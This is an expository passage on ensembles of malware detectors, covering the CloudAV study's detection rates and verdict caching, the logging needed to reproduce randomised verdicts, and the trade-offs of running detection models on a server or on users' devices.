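Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008), in *CloudAV*, ran ten antivirus engines and two behavioural detectors as a service on a campus network. A small program on each computer sent new executables to the service, which combined the engines' results and returned a report. The researchers ran it in university computer labs for more than six months. They also tested the antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. These are the average detection rates for all combinations of a given size, when one detection is enough to flag a file:

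| Engines | Malware from the last three months | Malware from the last week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 94.4% |

Over the year's malware, ten engines caught 98%, compared with 83% for a single engine. The choice of engines also mattered a lot. The best three caught 93.6% of the last week's malware, almost as much as all ten, while the worst three caught 69.1%, less than the best single engine. Most of the engines needed paid licences, but four that the researchers could use for free caught 88.0%. Nobody had designed the malware to evade this group of engines, so the gain might be smaller against an attacker who expected all ten.

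An engine took an average of 1.3 seconds to analyse a file, but users seldom had to wait because the service saved its verdicts. On 50 lab computers, people and background processes launched programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different programs were involved, and the service could reuse a saved verdict for about 99.8% of launches. Analysing all 217 programs afresh every day with twelve engines would have taken about 2,600 analyses, far fewer than running one engine at every launch. Email attachments and downloads may repeat less often, and an attacker who changes one byte of each file forces a new analysis every time.

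Running more engines also gave attackers more software to break into. Antivirus programs run with high privileges, and attackers had already exploited bugs in them. Oberheide and colleagues therefore ran each engine in its own virtual machine, which they could reset if a malicious file took it over.

### When nobody can reproduce a verdict

Suppose a detector picks a model at random for each query, and one in five of its models wrongly flags a company's payroll program. If the company complains and a support worker submits the same program, it has a four in five chance of passing. The worker may then close the complaint while the detector keeps flagging the program on about one launch in five. Two offices of the same company could also get different verdicts on the same invoice.

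An analyst investigating a break-in similarly has to work out whether the malicious file passed because every model misses it or because random selection happened to pick the only one that does. If every model misses it, the defender needs new training data or features. Otherwise, replacing one model or stopping attackers from retrying may be enough.

Regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, also become harder. If an update gives an important benign file a 10% chance of being flagged, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. The tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Running every member on the file is quicker, since the tester can calculate the chance of a flag from the members' verdicts and the probability of drawing each member.

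A voting system can give different answers for the same file even without deliberate randomness. CloudAV could decide without an engine that was slow or had failed, so the file might get a different verdict when all the engines were working.

To repair this, the system has to log enough for an analyst to repeat each decision:

- the file's hash, and either the file itself or the extracted features
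- the versions of the feature extractor, models, thresholds and voting rule
- which model the system drew, and with what probability
- the score from each member that ran, and which members failed or timed out
- whether the system reused a saved verdict

The operator also has to keep the old models, or the version numbers in the log will be useless. Storing them takes fairly little space. Five models of 0.7 GB each, replaced every week, add up to 182 GB in a year. If a secret key and the file's contents determine the draw, the analyst can repeat it with the same key. But nobody can replay the hardware errors that Islam and colleagues produced by lowering a processor's voltage, so a log for that detector would have to record each score when it is produced.

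Saved verdicts make answers more consistent and stop an attacker from gaining anything by resubmitting an identical file. But the operator has to discard them when the models change, or the old evasions will keep working.

Logs can also help catch earlier mistakes. For malware that one antivirus product in the CloudAV study first missed but later detected, the average delay was about 48 days. Because CloudAV kept the files and a record of which computers had run them, operators could rescan old files after an update and find the infected machines. A defender who replaces models could do the same with each new model. The logs need strong protection, though, because the members' scores would be very useful to an attacker.

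### On a server or on the user's device

If the models run on a server, the defender can limit queries, look for a series of similar files and replace a model in one place. The attacker sees only the verdicts. But users have to send their files to someone else. Oberheide and colleagues note that this may be unacceptable to some users, such as a law firm. An offline computer can't get a verdict on a new file, so it has to block the file, allow it or rely on local antivirus software.

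If the models run on the user's device, an attacker can install the product, extract every model, and test files on them as often as they like without the defender noticing. Once a file evades every model, choosing among them at random can't stop it. Giving each device different models, as Song and colleagues proposed for cars, would at least mean that the extracted models aren't exact copies of those on other devices.

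The device also limits how many models the defender can use. *EXE-Bench* timed its detectors without a graphics processor because many users' computers lack a powerful one. Its speed scores imply that MalConv took about 0.02 seconds per file, while a version that votes over 100 randomly shortened copies of the file took about 1.7 seconds.

Many products combine the two arrangements, with quick checks on the device and slower ones on a server. This puts the first stage, already the weak point, where the attacker can study it most easily. In the standard version of OBELISK, signatures stopped about 75% of attack files when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker had extracted them. Ponte and colleagues point out that malware that gets past the checks on the device may have time to do damage before the server responds.

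Replacing models on devices is slower and uses more bandwidth. Sending five 20 MB models to a million devices transfers 100 TB per release. Offline devices keep the old models until they reconnect, so old evasions still work on them until then.
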